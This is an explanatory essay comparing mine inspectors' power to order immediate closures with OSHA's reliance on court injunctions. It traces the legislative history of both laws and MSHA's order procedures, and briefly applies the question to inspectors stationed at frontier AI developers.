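# Who can stop dangerous work: mine inspectors' closure orders, OSHA's court injunctions and inspectors at AI developers

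## Two laws for the same danger

Two agencies in the United States Department of Labor inspect workplaces for safety. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines and quarries under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most other private workplaces under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act). Both laws have a special procedure for imminent danger, roughly one that could kill or badly hurt someone before it can be fixed by ordinary means. An MSHA inspector who finds such a danger can order people out of the area on the spot, while an OSHA inspector can warn the people there and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court to stop the work.

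### One rock face, two inspectors

The likelihood that a rock face will fall doesn't affect whether MSHA or OSHA inspects it. Suppose a forty-foot face has a fresh crack behind its crest and an excavator loading stone at its foot. If a company is digging the rock to sell it, the site is a quarry and MSHA inspects it. If a contractor is cutting through the hill to build a public highway, OSHA does. According to MSHA's *Program Policy Manual*, the agency has jurisdiction where the purpose of the work is to extract or produce a mineral, but not where the mineral comes out incidentally, as it does in road cuts and railroad tunnels. OSHA normally has jurisdiction over pits dug for fill dirt, but MSHA has it if the pit is on mine property or serves a mine.

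In the quarry, the inspector has the authority to clear the ground within ten minutes. The inspector decides that the face is an imminent danger, works out how much of the quarry it threatens, and orders the operator (the company that runs the mine) to take people out of that area and keep them out. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, which now contains the Mine Act, this withdrawal order must be in writing, signed by the inspector, and describe the danger and the area. It stands until an authorized official finds that the danger has gone. The inspector doesn't need a judge's approval first. The operator can challenge the order before the independent Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, usually called the Mine Review Commission, but neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief from it in the meantime.

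On the highway job, the OSHA inspector may see the same crack and reach the same conclusion. Section 13 of the OSH Act (OSHA, *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*) requires the inspector to tell the workers and the employer about the danger, and that the inspector is recommending that the Secretary seek relief. The inspector can also urge the foreman to pull the excavator back, and the foreman may well agree. If the foreman refuses, the inspector cannot issue a withdrawal order. Before the government could compel the contractor to clear the cut, the Secretary would have to petition a federal district court and a judge would have to agree, which is unlikely to happen within ten minutes even in a fast court.

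Once a judge acts, the court's order can work much like a withdrawal order. It can bar people from the dangerous location and require whatever steps will remove the danger. It must exempt people needed to fix the hazard, to keep a continuous process able to restart, or to shut that process down safely, an exception that suits a refinery better than a mine. The two laws still differ over who can stop the work and how soon.

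### How often an inspector is there to see it

The power to stop work immediately is of little use if the official is almost never on site, and the two agencies differ greatly in how often their inspectors visit.

MSHA oversees relatively few workplaces. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, it covered 12,568 mines and 327,465 miners, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). Of those mines, 886 produced coal and the rest produced metals, stone, sand, gravel and other minerals. MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* puts the enforcement staff for fiscal 2026 at the equivalent of 1,213 full-time employees, or about one for every ten mines. That figure includes enforcement staff who aren't inspectors.

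OSHA has about the same number of federal enforcement staff, 1,176 according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, but a far larger jurisdiction. It shares the work with states that run their own OSHA-approved programs, known as state plans, which cover over 40 percent of American workers. The Labor Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, reported that OSHA and the states together expected to have about 1,720 inspectors in 2026, or one for every 84,000 workers, according to the industrial hygienists' association AIHA (2026).

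Counts of the federal inspectors alone vary. The inspector general counted 736, down from 846 in February 2024, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, counted 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The two federal counts probably differ in date or in whom they include, and the comparison with mining does not depend on which is right.

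The laws also differ in how often inspectors must visit. Congress required MSHA to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. For fiscal 2026 that came to roughly 20,000 inspections. MSHA recorded an average of 224 inspection hours per coal mine in fiscal 2025, compared with 21 at other mines.

MSHA reports completing nearly all of its required inspections, but the inspector general found that it missed nearly 1,600 of them between fiscal 2018 and 2021 while reporting a completion rate close to 100 percent, according to the National Law Review's *MSHA Faces Significant Challenges Meeting Its Mandate to Protect Miners*. If the yearly total was then near today's 20,000, that is about 2 percent. A later finding involves a smaller number but is perhaps more worrying. The trade publication Mining Connection reports that 176 mines went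 at least two years in a row without an inspection because MSHA had changed its rules for mines that inspectors could not get into at first. The agency's manual still excuses an inspection for any period in which inspectors tried to enter and the operator kept them out, though a mine that turns inspectors away is a poor one to skip, and MSHA leaves such attempts out of its completion figures.

OSHA has no comparable duty to visit each workplace on a schedule. It reported to Congress that its federal inspectors carried out 30,283 inspections in fiscal 2025 and that it planned 20,855 for fiscal 2026. State plans carried out another 38,335 in fiscal 2025. With 12 million workplaces, the combined 2025 total comes to about one inspection for every 175 workplaces. The AFL-CIO calculates that federal OSHA would need 191 years to inspect each workplace under its jurisdiction once.

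That last figure is an average, and inspections aren't spread evenly. About half of the federal inspections in fiscal 2025 were in construction, so the highway contractor with the cracked rock face is much more likely to see an inspector than an accountant's office. Most workplaces still go years without a visit. OSHA expects 70 to 80 percent of its inspections in fiscal 2027 to be prompted by an event such as a complaint, a serious injury or a death, whereas mine inspectors come even when nothing has happened.

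### What counts as an imminent danger

Mine inspectors have stronger power than OSHA inspectors to stop dangerous work, but the Mine Act's wording doesn't describe a graver kind of danger than the OSH Act's. In the table, the Mine Act's definition comes from MSHA's manual and the OSH Act's comes from section 13.

| | Mine Act | OSH Act |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist | A condition or practice in a mine | Conditions or practices in a place of employment that create a danger |
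| How likely, and how bad | It "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" | The same words |
| How soon | "before such condition or practice can be abated" | At once, or sooner than the Act's other "enforcement procedures" could remove the danger |

The harm and the likelihood are identical. What differs is the clock. In the quarry, the inspector compares the time until the rock might fall with the time it would take to make the face safe, by prying off the loose stone, say, or cutting the slope back. On the highway job, the comparison is with the time OSHA's ordinary enforcement would take, which means a written finding, a deadline and whatever follows if the employer misses it. (To abate a hazard, in both laws, is simply to correct it.)

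Ordinary enforcement will often be slower than a repair, so the OSH Act's definition, read literally, reaches at least as far as the Mine Act's and sometimes further. For example, a hazard might take an afternoon to fix and might kill someone within the month. The Mine Act's definition probably doesn't cover it, because the repair could come first. The hazard fits the OSH Act's definition well enough if a citation would take more than a month to get it fixed. This example is limited evidence, because judges and commissioners have added their own interpretations of these phrases. But the OSH Act is not limited to lesser dangers, so that cannot be why Congress gave OSHA inspectors the weaker power.

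Neither definition requires the company to have broken a rule. According to MSHA, an imminent danger in a mine usually involves a violation, but an inspector can also issue an order when the danger has a natural cause, such as heavy rain loosening a face that the operator had kept in good order. Under the manual, an inspector who sees no imminent danger may not use this kind of order merely to control what happens at the site.

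### Citations, orders and injunctions

Inspectors under both laws handle most problems with a citation, a written finding that the company broke a safety rule, with a deadline for fixing the problem. A citation by itself doesn't stop work. If the highway contractor has left out a required barrier, OSHA can cite the contractor and the excavator can go on digging. But if a mine operator hasn't fixed a cited problem by the deadline and nothing justifies more time, the mine inspector issues a withdrawal order, even without finding an imminent danger.

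An order is a legally binding command from an official, and a company that disobeys it faces penalties. An injunction is a court's command to do something or to stop doing it. A temporary restraining order is a short-term injunction for urgent cases, which a judge can sometimes grant before hearing from the other side.

The Mine Act also lets the Secretary ask a court for an injunction when an operator disobeys an order, shuts inspectors out, withholds records or has a pattern of violations that amounts to a continuing hazard. But when there is an imminent danger in a quarry, work is supposed to stop first, and the Secretary can go to court if the operator defies the inspector. On the highway job, the government needs a court order before it can make anyone stop.

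### Where the power to stop can sit

Lawmakers can give the official on site, an agency's leadership or a court the power to stop dangerous work. Front-line stop power lets the individual official halt work without prior approval. Leadership stop power reserves the decision for the head of the agency or a few senior officials.

The Mine Act contains all of these, sorted largely by how much time there is to act. The inspector alone acts on an imminent danger. A less familiar provision in the U.S. Code covers conditions that are not yet an imminent danger, that no existing technology can effectively correct, and that may become one if mining continues. There the inspector only gives notice. The Secretary investigates, offers a public hearing and then decides whether to close the area, and MSHA's manual forbids its inspectors and district officials to act under the provision before consulting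 headquarters. Courts deal with operators who defy orders or keep breaking the rules. So even in mining, Congress did not trust the inspector with every closure, though it did where waiting for someone more senior could lead to deaths.

Under the OSH Act, only a court can order dangerous work to stop, and only the Secretary can ask it to. OSHA's leadership therefore has something close to a veto over stopping work but cannot order the stop itself. If the Secretary declines to go to court, the work continues unless workers who may be harmed persuade a judge that the refusal was arbitrary. The inspector is usually the only government official who has seen the hazard in person, but can only make a recommendation.

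One argument for that arrangement is that a single inspector can be mistaken, and a mistaken order idles a site and costs its owner money. Senior officials can consult specialists and treat similar cases alike, and a judge has no stake in the agency's reputation. But officials and judges rely on someone else's description of the hazard, and the people under the rock face may be hurt while they decide.

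The same choice arises in overseeing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A training run, the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further, often lasts weeks or months. Some proposals for oversight rely on embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, close to the access an employee has. A government could station its own inspectors there on similar terms, and one of them might come to believe that a run in progress was dangerous. Should that inspector be able to halt the run alone, as a mine inspector can clear a quarry, or should only the agency's leaders have that power?

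## Why Congress trusted mine inspectors and not OSHA inspectors

In December 1969 Congress gave coal mine inspectors a broad power to order miners out of a mine immediately. In December 1970 it refused OSHA inspectors anything similar. Both laws came from the ninety-first Congress, whose members are unlikely to have lost faith in inspectors within a year. But coal mine inspectors had already been able to close mines since 1952, under a power that Congress created after one disaster and widened after another. The sponsors of the OSH bill wanted to create a closure power in a single step, covering almost every private employer in the country, and they gave it up to protect the rest of the bill.

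### How disasters built the mine inspector's power

In 1907 an explosion killed 362 coal miners at Monongah, West Virginia, the worst mine disaster in American history. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines to promote mine safety, according to *The Job Safety Law of 1970* by the Labor Department historian Judson MacLaury. The Bureau's engineers could study explosions and give advice, but they had no right to enter a mine if the owner objected.

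Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941, after a series of explosions the year before. They could record hazards and publish what they found, but they could not enforce anything. An inspector who found a tunnel thick with explosive coal dust could recommend that the operator clean it up, and if the operator ignored the advice, only the state could order the mine closed. In March 1947 an explosion killed 111 men at Centralia, Illinois, in a mine where inspectors had repeatedly reported dangerous dust.

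Congress first gave federal inspectors the power to close mines after another Illinois explosion killed 119 men at West Frankfort in December 1951. Under the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952, an inspector who found an imminent danger could order everyone out without asking a judge. The power covered only the usual causes of mass death, such as explosions, fires, floods and accidents to the trains and hoists that carried miners, and not the roof falls that killed miners one or two at a time. Until 1966, the enforcement provisions also exempted mines with fewer than fifteen people underground. The same law checked this power by letting operators ask the Bureau's director to lift an order, or take it to a new Federal Coal Mine Safety Board of Review outside the Bureau.

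In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. The 1969 Coal Act that followed let an inspector clear part of a coal mine because of any imminent danger, where earlier law had covered only certain kinds of accident. It applied to surface coal mines as well as underground ones, and it introduced fines for ordinary safety violations. It also moved appeals into the Department of the Interior, which employed the inspectors. The Secretary of the Interior could delegate appeals to a board within the department. Representative John Dent of Pennsylvania, who helped write the law, liked this arrangement because the Secretary would still be responsible for the appeals, according to the Congressional Record (1970).

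Two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 26 people in March 1976, including three federal inspectors who had gone in after the first explosion. The 1977 Mine Act left closure decisions with inspectors. It brought metal, stone and other mines, which had been under a separate and weaker law since 1966, under the same law as coal mines. It also moved enforcement from the Interior Department, which had the additional job of encouraging mineral production, to the Labor Department. Operators' challenges went to the new Mine Review Commission, which is independent of both departments.

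Between 1952 and 1977, Congress only expanded mine inspectors' power, but it twice changed who reviewed their use of it, from an outside board to the department itself and then to an outside commission. It never required inspectors in those years to wait for a judge before clearing people from an imminent danger.

### What the 1970 bills would have allowed

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a general job safety law in 1968, but it never came to a vote. President Richard Nixon sent Congress his own version in 1969. The two bills differed mainly over who would write and enforce the safety rules. Johnson's gave both jobs to the Secretary of Labor, while Nixon's gave them to a five-member board and limited the Labor Department to inspecting workplaces. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a leading business lobby, had fought Johnson's bill and supported Nixon's, mainly because of the board, according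 to MacLaury. The unions wanted the Labor Department in charge. The dispute over imminent danger was part of this larger argument about how much power the Secretary and the Secretary's staff should have.

Two New Jersey Democrats, Senator Harrison Williams and Representative Dominick Daniels, sponsored the bills that reached the floor in 1970. In the House, William Steiger, a Wisconsin Republican, offered a substitute, a complete bill to replace Daniels's. The bills differed in who had the power to stop work. The table's details of the Democratic bills come from notes to *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court opinion that reviewed the debate.

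| Version | Who could stop the work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daniels bill, from the House committee | The Secretary of Labor, acting through an inspector | Five days |
| Williams bill, from the Senate committee | The Labor Department, if a regional director agreed | 72 hours |
| Williams bill, as the Senate passed it | The Labor Department, if an official confirmed by the Senate authorized it | 72 hours; the employer had to hear the reasons first |
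| Steiger substitute | A federal court, at the Secretary's request | Set by the court |
| The OSH Act | A federal court, at the Secretary's request | Set by the court |

Some accounts of the rejected clause mention only 72 hours, but that was the Senate's limit. The House committee's bill allowed five days.

The difference in who decided matters more than the difference in length. Only the Daniels bill came close to the mine inspector's power. It formally gave the authority to the Secretary, but both sides in the House discussed it as something an inspector would do on the spot. The Senate's bill at first required approval from a regional director, and in the end from a more senior official nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. That is nearer to a stop power held by leadership, and such posts can stay empty. Dent told the House that the Bureau of Mines had just gone nearly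 a year without a director while the Senate held up the nomination. He was arguing against Nixon's board, but the same delay could have left nobody in office to approve an urgent closure.

The Senate's bill may have given inspectors more authority than the table suggests. Fluegel (1979), in *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work*, cites a remark by Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, and concludes that an inspector apparently needed a senior official's approval only to close a plant "in substantial part". If so, an inspector could have shut down a single machine or bay without approval, which would have been a sensible compromise. Fluegel's conclusion is tentative, though, and one senator's remark is thin evidence of how the clause would have worked.

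Some representatives also doubted that the House clause would bind employers. William Hathaway, a Maine Democrat, argued that an employer could refuse the inspector's order, and the inspector would then have to go to court anyway. Carl Perkins of Kentucky, who chaired the committee that produced the bill, agreed. Steiger thought the employer might face a penalty for refusing, but Hathaway could not find one in the bill.

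If Hathaway was right, the Daniels clause was much weaker than a mine inspector's order, which carries penalties for disobedience. He still wanted to keep the clause because he expected most manufacturers to shut the dangerous section when an inspector told them to, which would save the courts a lot of work.

### Lives, hearings and strikes

Supporters of a strong bill talked mostly about deaths. Daniels put the toll at 14,500 workers a year, more than in some years of the Vietnam War. That was a reason to pass a law, but Steiger's substitute would also have been a law. Supporters needed a narrower argument for letting officials close workplaces themselves.

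Daniels's best evidence was that other governments already let officials shut down dangerous work. In a written note, he said that 36 states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing this, and that there was "no documentation" for business's fear of abuse. But Perkins gave the same number, 36, for states with a different provision, a general duty on employers to keep workplaces safe, so one of them may have mixed up the two. The lack of recorded abuse would also be more reassuring if the states had used the power often. By Dent's count, sixteen states had a dozen safety inspectors or fewer, and four had none.

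Dent cited the coal mine law as a precedent. He said opponents had told him that the bill would close every mine in the country, and "It never closed them down." This was a fair answer to the wilder predictions, though the law had been in effect for less than a year. Dent expected some inspectors to follow the letter of the law without the brains to interpret it, so he wanted the Secretary to be able to cancel a bad order quickly. He therefore preferred a single responsible official to a board, whose members might not be around when an employer needed them.

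The opponents accepted that some work ought to stop at once, but they objected to letting an inspector stop it. John Anderson, an Illinois Republican, called closure by an inspector an "arbitrary power". Edwin Eshleman of Pennsylvania complained that the bill set no objective standard and no effective check on the inspector's judgment. The bill did define imminent danger, in much the same words that the OSH Act now uses, but Eshleman was right that the inspector would decide whether a particular press or trench met the definition.

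They also worried that an inspector might close a business by mistake. H. Allen Smith of California wanted a court to establish the facts first, because closing a business without a hearing could damage it. John Erlenborn of Illinois argued that if the employer had already been to court, a judge would know the case, and the employer could return the same day or the next to ask for the order to be lifted. Under the Daniels bill, he said, the employer would have to find a court and establish its jurisdiction while the plant stood idle, quite possibly for the full five days.

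Smith's argument is weaker than it looks, because a court can also issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the employer. Erlenborn was relying on this when he promised that the courts would be fast. The wording that Daniels later borrowed from Steiger let such an order last up to five days, the same limit as in the original Daniels bill, so under either plan an employer could lose up to five days of work before getting a hearing. Steiger did add a real safeguard, because a judge from outside the agency had to be persuaded first, but that judge would hear only the government's side.

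The remaining objection concerned strikes. Senator John Tower of Texas, Representative Robert Michel of Illinois and the minority on the House committee feared that closures would drag the government into labor disputes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's notes, some of them worried in particular about the pressure on an inspector during a strike. For example, a union in a bitter contract fight could call in an inspector, point to a doubtful crane and press for an order that shut the whole shop. The inspector would then have to judge the danger in front of an angry workforce, and one side would call the decision partisan whichever way it went.

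This fear is easy to confuse with the objection to what critics called the "strike with pay" clause in the Daniels bill, under which workers could in some circumstances stay away from toxic substances and keep their wages. Fluegel quotes Michel's warning that unions would use the bill to get around their promises not to strike, and connects it to the pay clause. The warning therefore has little bearing on whether inspectors could be trusted with closures.

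By the end, the two sides hardly disagreed about how quickly a court could act. Steiger told the House that federal judges could be reached at any hour. Erlenborn expected a court order to take a few hours at most. After giving up the closure clause, Daniels said the Secretary should be able to get an order in minutes. He gave no example of a court moving that fast, and he had reason to be optimistic because he was trying to reassure his own supporters about the concession. Even a few hours, though quick for a court, may be too long for someone working beneath a cracked beam.

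### How the clause was lost

Daniels announced on November 23, 1970, that he would drop the closure power. He said that businessmen everywhere had told him how much they feared it, and that he wanted a bill to pass. He did not say that the critics had persuaded him. William Randall, a Missouri Democrat, said the closure power was the most frequent complaint in his mail. MacLaury writes that the Chamber of Commerce had campaigned against the Democratic bill during that autumn's elections, and the campaign probably accounts for some of those letters.

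The new wording copied Steiger's approach but added compensation for mistakes. If the Secretary unreasonably failed to go to court and an employee was harmed as a result, the employee could sue the United States. If a court wrongly stopped an employer's work, the employer could recover losses up to a sum the court had set in advance. The committee's bill had already allowed lawsuits over arbitrary closure orders and arbitrary refusals to issue them. Both of Daniels's versions therefore treated failing to stop dangerous work as a serious mistake, as well as stopping work wrongly.

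The closure clause was one of several concessions Daniels offered. He also offered to drop the "strike with pay" clause and to soften the general duty on employers. He would not give up the Secretary's authority to write and enforce the rules, which mattered more to the unions. William Scherle, an Iowa Republican, accused the Democrats of pressing "the panic button" because they knew that Steiger's bill would win. It won the next day, and the House never voted on Daniels's amendments.

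That left the Senate's clause, which went to a conference committee, where members of both chambers settle the differences between their bills. The conferees leaned toward labor and adopted the Senate's bill almost unchanged. According to MacLaury, the Senate gave way on only one significant point, the closure power. The House received the final bill in December, and its Republican opponents dropped their plans to fight it once they heard that Nixon approved.

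MacLaury doesn't explain why the conferees chose to concede the closure power. A likely reason is that nobody on the House side was still defending it. Steiger's bill had never contained one, and Daniels had publicly abandoned his own. The conferees needed to give the House something, and House Democrats had already offered to drop this power.

### Which explanations hold up

People who compare the two laws tend to explain the difference by pointing out that coal mining was a single, visibly deadly industry, that miners had a strong union, or that mines already had federal inspectors. The events of 1970 support some of these explanations better than others.

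There is good evidence that visible disasters drove the mining laws. Daniels told the House that legislatures usually passed safety laws after a major disaster in one dangerous industry, and he named Farmington as the main reason for the 1969 Coal Act. But James Scheuer, a New York Democrat, cited insurance figures showing that tunnel construction workers died in accidents at three times the rate of coal miners, and electrical construction workers at twice the rate. If Congress had granted closure powers according to risk, tunnel inspectors would have received them before coal mine inspectors.

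Coal mining stood apart because a single accident could kill many workers at once. Across all American workplaces, 14,500 people died each year, which meant that about every two days as many died as in the Farmington mine explosion. Frank Annunzio of Illinois, a former state labor director, observed that these deaths had not yet aroused any great public outcry. Many of the worst hazards described in the hearings, such as asbestos and chemical fumes, also did their harm slowly, and the power to clear a room for 72 hours does little to prevent a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

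In the debate, Steiger contrasted laws for single industries, including the coal law, with a bill that reached every kind of business. He used the contrast to argue for a separate board to write safety standards, and did not apply it to closures. One could reasonably extend his argument to justify treating the two kinds of inspectors differently. An inspector who has spent twenty years in coal mines probably recognizes a bad roof, while an OSHA inspector might visit a foundry one day and a chemical plant the next, and would presumably make more mistakes.

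There is less evidence for the union explanation. The AFL-CIO backed the Democratic bills, but Congress still left out the closure power, so union support was not enough. In the 1970 debate, unions came up mainly as a reason to refuse the power, because of the worry about strikes. That worry should have applied at least as strongly to coal, since coal miners were heavily unionized and struck often. The miners' union may well have helped win the mining laws, but the debate over the OSH Act can't show whether it did.

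The federal government did have a more established inspection force for coal mines than for other workplaces. Federal inspectors had been going into coal mines since 1941 and had been able to close them since 1952. For other workplaces, Dent counted fewer than 100 federal safety inspectors and about 1,600 state ones. Joseph Gaydos of Pennsylvania, another supporter of the Daniels bill, pointed out that the states had 2,800 game wardens. Congress would have been giving the closure power to a workforce that mostly did not exist yet. Dent reported that some employers were really objecting to the poor federal inspections they had already seen, which is the closest anyone in the debate came to arguing that inspectors were too inexperienced. Anderson, Eshleman and Erlenborn objected more broadly to an inspector having this power without a judge, and more training would not have met that objection.

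Their objection, as stated, applies to mines too. A mine inspector can be wrong, a closed mine loses money, and a miners' strike puts pressure on everyone nearby. The House did not have to explain why it accepted such a power in mines but considered it arbitrary in factories, because the OSH bill left mines under their own laws and nobody was proposing to change those.

The different starting points probably explain more than any difference between the industries. In coal, opponents of closure orders would have had to take away a power that inspectors had held for seventeen years, in the months after the Farmington disaster. In 1970, supporters had to win a new power for OSHA inspectors, without a recent disaster to strengthen their case and while business campaigned against them. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits with Daniels giving the power up while still saying that nobody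 had documented any abuse of it. When Congress returned to mine safety in 1977, it had seen OSHA work through the courts for more than six years. It kept the mine inspectors' power, extended the coal regime to every other kind of mine, and left OSHA's procedure unchanged.

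## How a mine inspector closes part of a mine

One paragraph of the Mine Act, section 107(a), sets out the power that Congress kept in 1977. MSHA's manuals give the detailed procedure, including which boxes on the form to leave blank.

### Finding the danger

The danger has to exist when the inspector issues the order, so under MSHA's *Citation and Order Writing Handbook* (2025), an inspector can't use section 107(a) for a past accident unless the danger is still there. But the inspector doesn't have to see anyone exposed to it. If the excavator driver has gone to lunch when the inspector notices the crack in the quarry face, the inspector can still issue an order, because the driver will be back under the crack within the hour.

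An inspector can issue a closure order even if the operator has followed every rule. At Utah Power & Light's Cottonwood Mine, MSHA issued an order after tests showed that the drivers of large diesel scoops had serious blind spots, but it charged no violation, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*. The mine already had lighting and traffic procedures to reduce the risk, and the Mine Review Commission later cancelled the order. The danger must still be imminent, a word that the commission and the courts have interpreted at length.

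Inspectors judge most hazards, such as a cracked rock face, without a numerical limit, but MSHA gives them one for poisonous air. The federal research institute NIOSH publishes the concentrations at which many gases and vapors are immediately dangerous to life or health. If a reading exceeds the limit for that gas or vapor plus an allowance for sampling error, the inspector must issue an order. Below the limit, the inspector may still issue one, for example if miners complain of dizziness, headaches or slowed reflexes.

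### Deciding how much to close

The inspector also decides how much of the mine to clear. Section 107(a) defines this as the area "throughout which the danger exists" but doesn't specify how to determine it. In the quarry, the inspector might clear the ground below the crack and a strip behind the crest, but let the stone crusher on the far side of the site keep running.

A closure order often covers only a small area. Mining Connection describes an imminent-danger order that MSHA issued because a miner was working 13 feet above the ground without proper fall protection. An order can also apply to a single machine, which the inspector identifies by its maker, model, serial number and color.

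The U.S. Code lets some people stay in the closed area or enter it. They are anyone the operator or the inspector considers necessary for removing the danger, public officials whose duties take them there, qualified representatives of the miners who need to investigate the conditions, and consultants to any of these people. The operator therefore has some say in who goes back under the rock face, which is sensible because its crew probably knows best how to bring the loose stone down. If the danger is bad air, MSHA tells inspectors to let back in only miners who are wearing protective equipment and working on the controls, such as ventilation.

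### Speaking first and writing later

The Mine Act requires a signed, written order, but stopping to write one while someone stands under a failing rock face would leave them in danger longer. In such cases, MSHA uses an oral order. The inspector tells the operator's representative to get people out, makes a note of the order as soon as practical, and fills in the form afterwards.

On the form, the inspector has to describe the danger and the area in detail. The inspector also records the full name and job title of the person who received the oral order, with the time, the place and the reason. MSHA normally keeps names out of the narrative on its citations. Imminent-danger orders are one of the few exceptions, perhaps because people can easily end up disputing who heard what when an order is spoken. The inspector leaves the deadline for repairs blank because people have to stay out until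 the repairs are finished.

The written order can arrive much later. In 2014, an inspector at a United Salt operation gave a different kind of withdrawal order verbally, wrote it up that evening and delivered it between seven and eight the next morning, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission.

The inspector doesn't have to ask a supervisor or a judge before doing any of this. MSHA requires more consultation when an operator refuses to let an inspector into the mine. The inspector must contact a supervisor immediately, and the supervisor must consult the district office before anyone issues a withdrawal order over the refusal. The rules probably differ because a refusal of entry is less urgent than a rock face that might kill someone.

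If a broken rule contributed to the danger, the inspector writes a separate citation and links it to the order. The inspector may also issue a second withdrawal order for the same condition. The Mine Review Commission allowed this in 1991, in a case where miners had cleaned up spillage at an unguarded conveyor roller while the belt was running, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEVA 89-192*. These citations can have consequences for individual managers. Under MSHA's policy manual, the district office has 30 days to review each citation that contributed to an imminent-danger order and look for signs that someone broke the rule knowingly or willfully.

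### Reopening the area

An inspector can end an order only after finding that both the danger and its causes are gone. In the quarry, someone would have to bring down the loose rock or cut the slope back. Moving the excavator away wouldn't be enough. The inspector then records what the operator did, and MSHA doesn't accept "It's been fixed" as a description. The inspector also has to close any linked citations before ending the order.

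Terminating an order in this way leaves it on the mine's record. Vacating it cancels it, as though the inspector should never have issued it. An inspector can close an area and reopen it without permission, but MSHA requires the district manager's written approval to vacate the order. MSHA says the purpose is proper coordination and documentation. The rule also gives inspectors some protection from operators who pressure them to withdraw an order, and managers find out when one of their inspectors has made a mistake.

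### When the operator refuses

If the quarry foreman hears the order and sends the excavator back to the face, the inspector should issue a citation for disobeying section 107(a), according to MSHA's policy manual. Disobeying an order violates the Mine Act itself rather than one of MSHA's safety standards, and under the handbook, inspectors should always mark such violations as having "no likelihood" of causing injury. They record the hazard itself on the order and on any citation linked to it.

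If an operator keeps defying a withdrawal order, the district manager can propose a further penalty for each day it does so, after consulting headquarters. The manual gives the 1977 Act's ceiling of $1,000 a day, which inflation adjustments have since raised. MSHA also reviews every citation for working in violation of a withdrawal order to see whether someone acted knowingly or willfully. According to the law chapter *Inspections and Investigations*, an operator that refuses to comply because it doubts the order is proper still risks civil and criminal penalties, including imprisonment.

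These steps do not physically remove the excavator. If a confrontation seems about to turn violent, inspectors are instructed to leave the property and call a supervisor. To force the operator to comply, the district manager notifies MSHA's investigations office, which helps bring in the Labor Department's regional lawyers. Those lawyers work with the U.S. Attorney to seek an injunction from a federal court. At that point MSHA, much like OSHA, has to wait for a judge. The mine inspector's advantage is that an operator who keeps working is already breaking the law and faces penalties whether or not a judge ever hears the case. That is presumably enough to make most operators obey.

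### The other orders that clear a mine

Imminent danger is only one of the grounds for ordering miners out. In the table, a "significant and substantial" violation is reasonably likely to lead to a reasonably serious injury or illness. An "unwarrantable failure" involves aggravated conduct, which is worse than ordinary negligence, such as when a foreman knows about a hazard and does not fix it. The details come from MSHA's handbook and policy manual.

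| Section of the Mine Act | What triggers the order | Who issues it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104(b), failure to correct | The operator misses the deadline on a citation and nothing justifies more time | The inspector | The operator corrects the violation and the inspector terminates the order |
| 104(d), unwarrantable failure | The mine has a citation for a significant and substantial violation that was an unwarrantable failure, and an inspector finds another unwarrantable failure within 90 days | The inspector | The operator corrects the violation; further unwarrantable failures bring more orders until a complete inspection finds none |
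| 104(e), pattern of violations | The mine has a pattern notice, and an inspector finds a new significant and substantial violation within 90 days | The district manager issues the notice and the inspector issues the orders | The operator corrects the violation; the notice itself lasts until a complete inspection finds no significant and substantial violations, or 90 days pass without one |
| 104(g), untrained miners | A miner lacks required safety training | The inspector | The miner completes the training |
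| 103(k), control after an accident | An accident, which can be an explosion, fire or flood, or an injury or death | An inspector who is at the mine | MSHA approves the operator's plan for returning the area to normal and terminates the order, often after relaxing it in stages |

Unlike section 107(a) orders, most of these orders are meant to put pressure on an operator that has ignored a deadline or keeps breaking the rules, and the danger may not be imminent. The U.S. Code provides for a 104(d) order even where the violation causes no imminent danger. Some withdrawal orders don't require anyone to leave. When an operator fails to file an injury report on time and then misses the deadline for correcting that, the inspector can issue a 104(b) order and write "No area affected" as the location.

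A 104(g) order applies to individual miners rather than to an area of the mine. Mining Connection describes inspections in which MSHA found two untrained miners at a site and ordered them to stay out until they had completed their training. If an order names several miners, the inspector can let each one return after finishing the training.

The order closest in urgency to a section 107(a) imminent-danger order is a 103(k) order. An inspector can issue both at the same accident, according to MSHA's *Citation and Order Explanations*. Section 103(j) covers accidents that need a rescue. MSHA can issue a 103(j) order by telephone before anyone arrives, but the handbook requires the district manager to direct it.

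A 103(k) order can begin within minutes but take much longer to end, as a case from Illinois shows. In February 2018 a hospital doctor told the local police that a miner at the M-Class mine had carbon monoxide poisoning, and the police called MSHA's hotline. According to commissioners Rajkovich, Young and Althen in *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC*, an inspector arrived at 10:43 p.m. and suspended work in the area at 10:55, before checking the mine's gas records. He then went underground, found no elevated carbon monoxide, and had released the area by 1:25 a.m.

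The next morning the inspector changed the order to take a diesel air compressor out of service while MSHA investigated whether it was the source of the gas. MSHA asked the company for a plan to prevent exposure, rejected the first one, and couldn't agree with the company on a second. The company got its compressor back on April 4, more than five weeks after the order began. MSHA never found elevated levels of the gas or a source for it, and the company argued that there had been no accident. Still, the inspector seems to have acted reasonably. He had a doctor's warning, stopped work in one area, and reopened it within three hours. The long delay came afterwards, when there was no longer an emergency and the dispute was over a plan.

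### How often inspectors use the power

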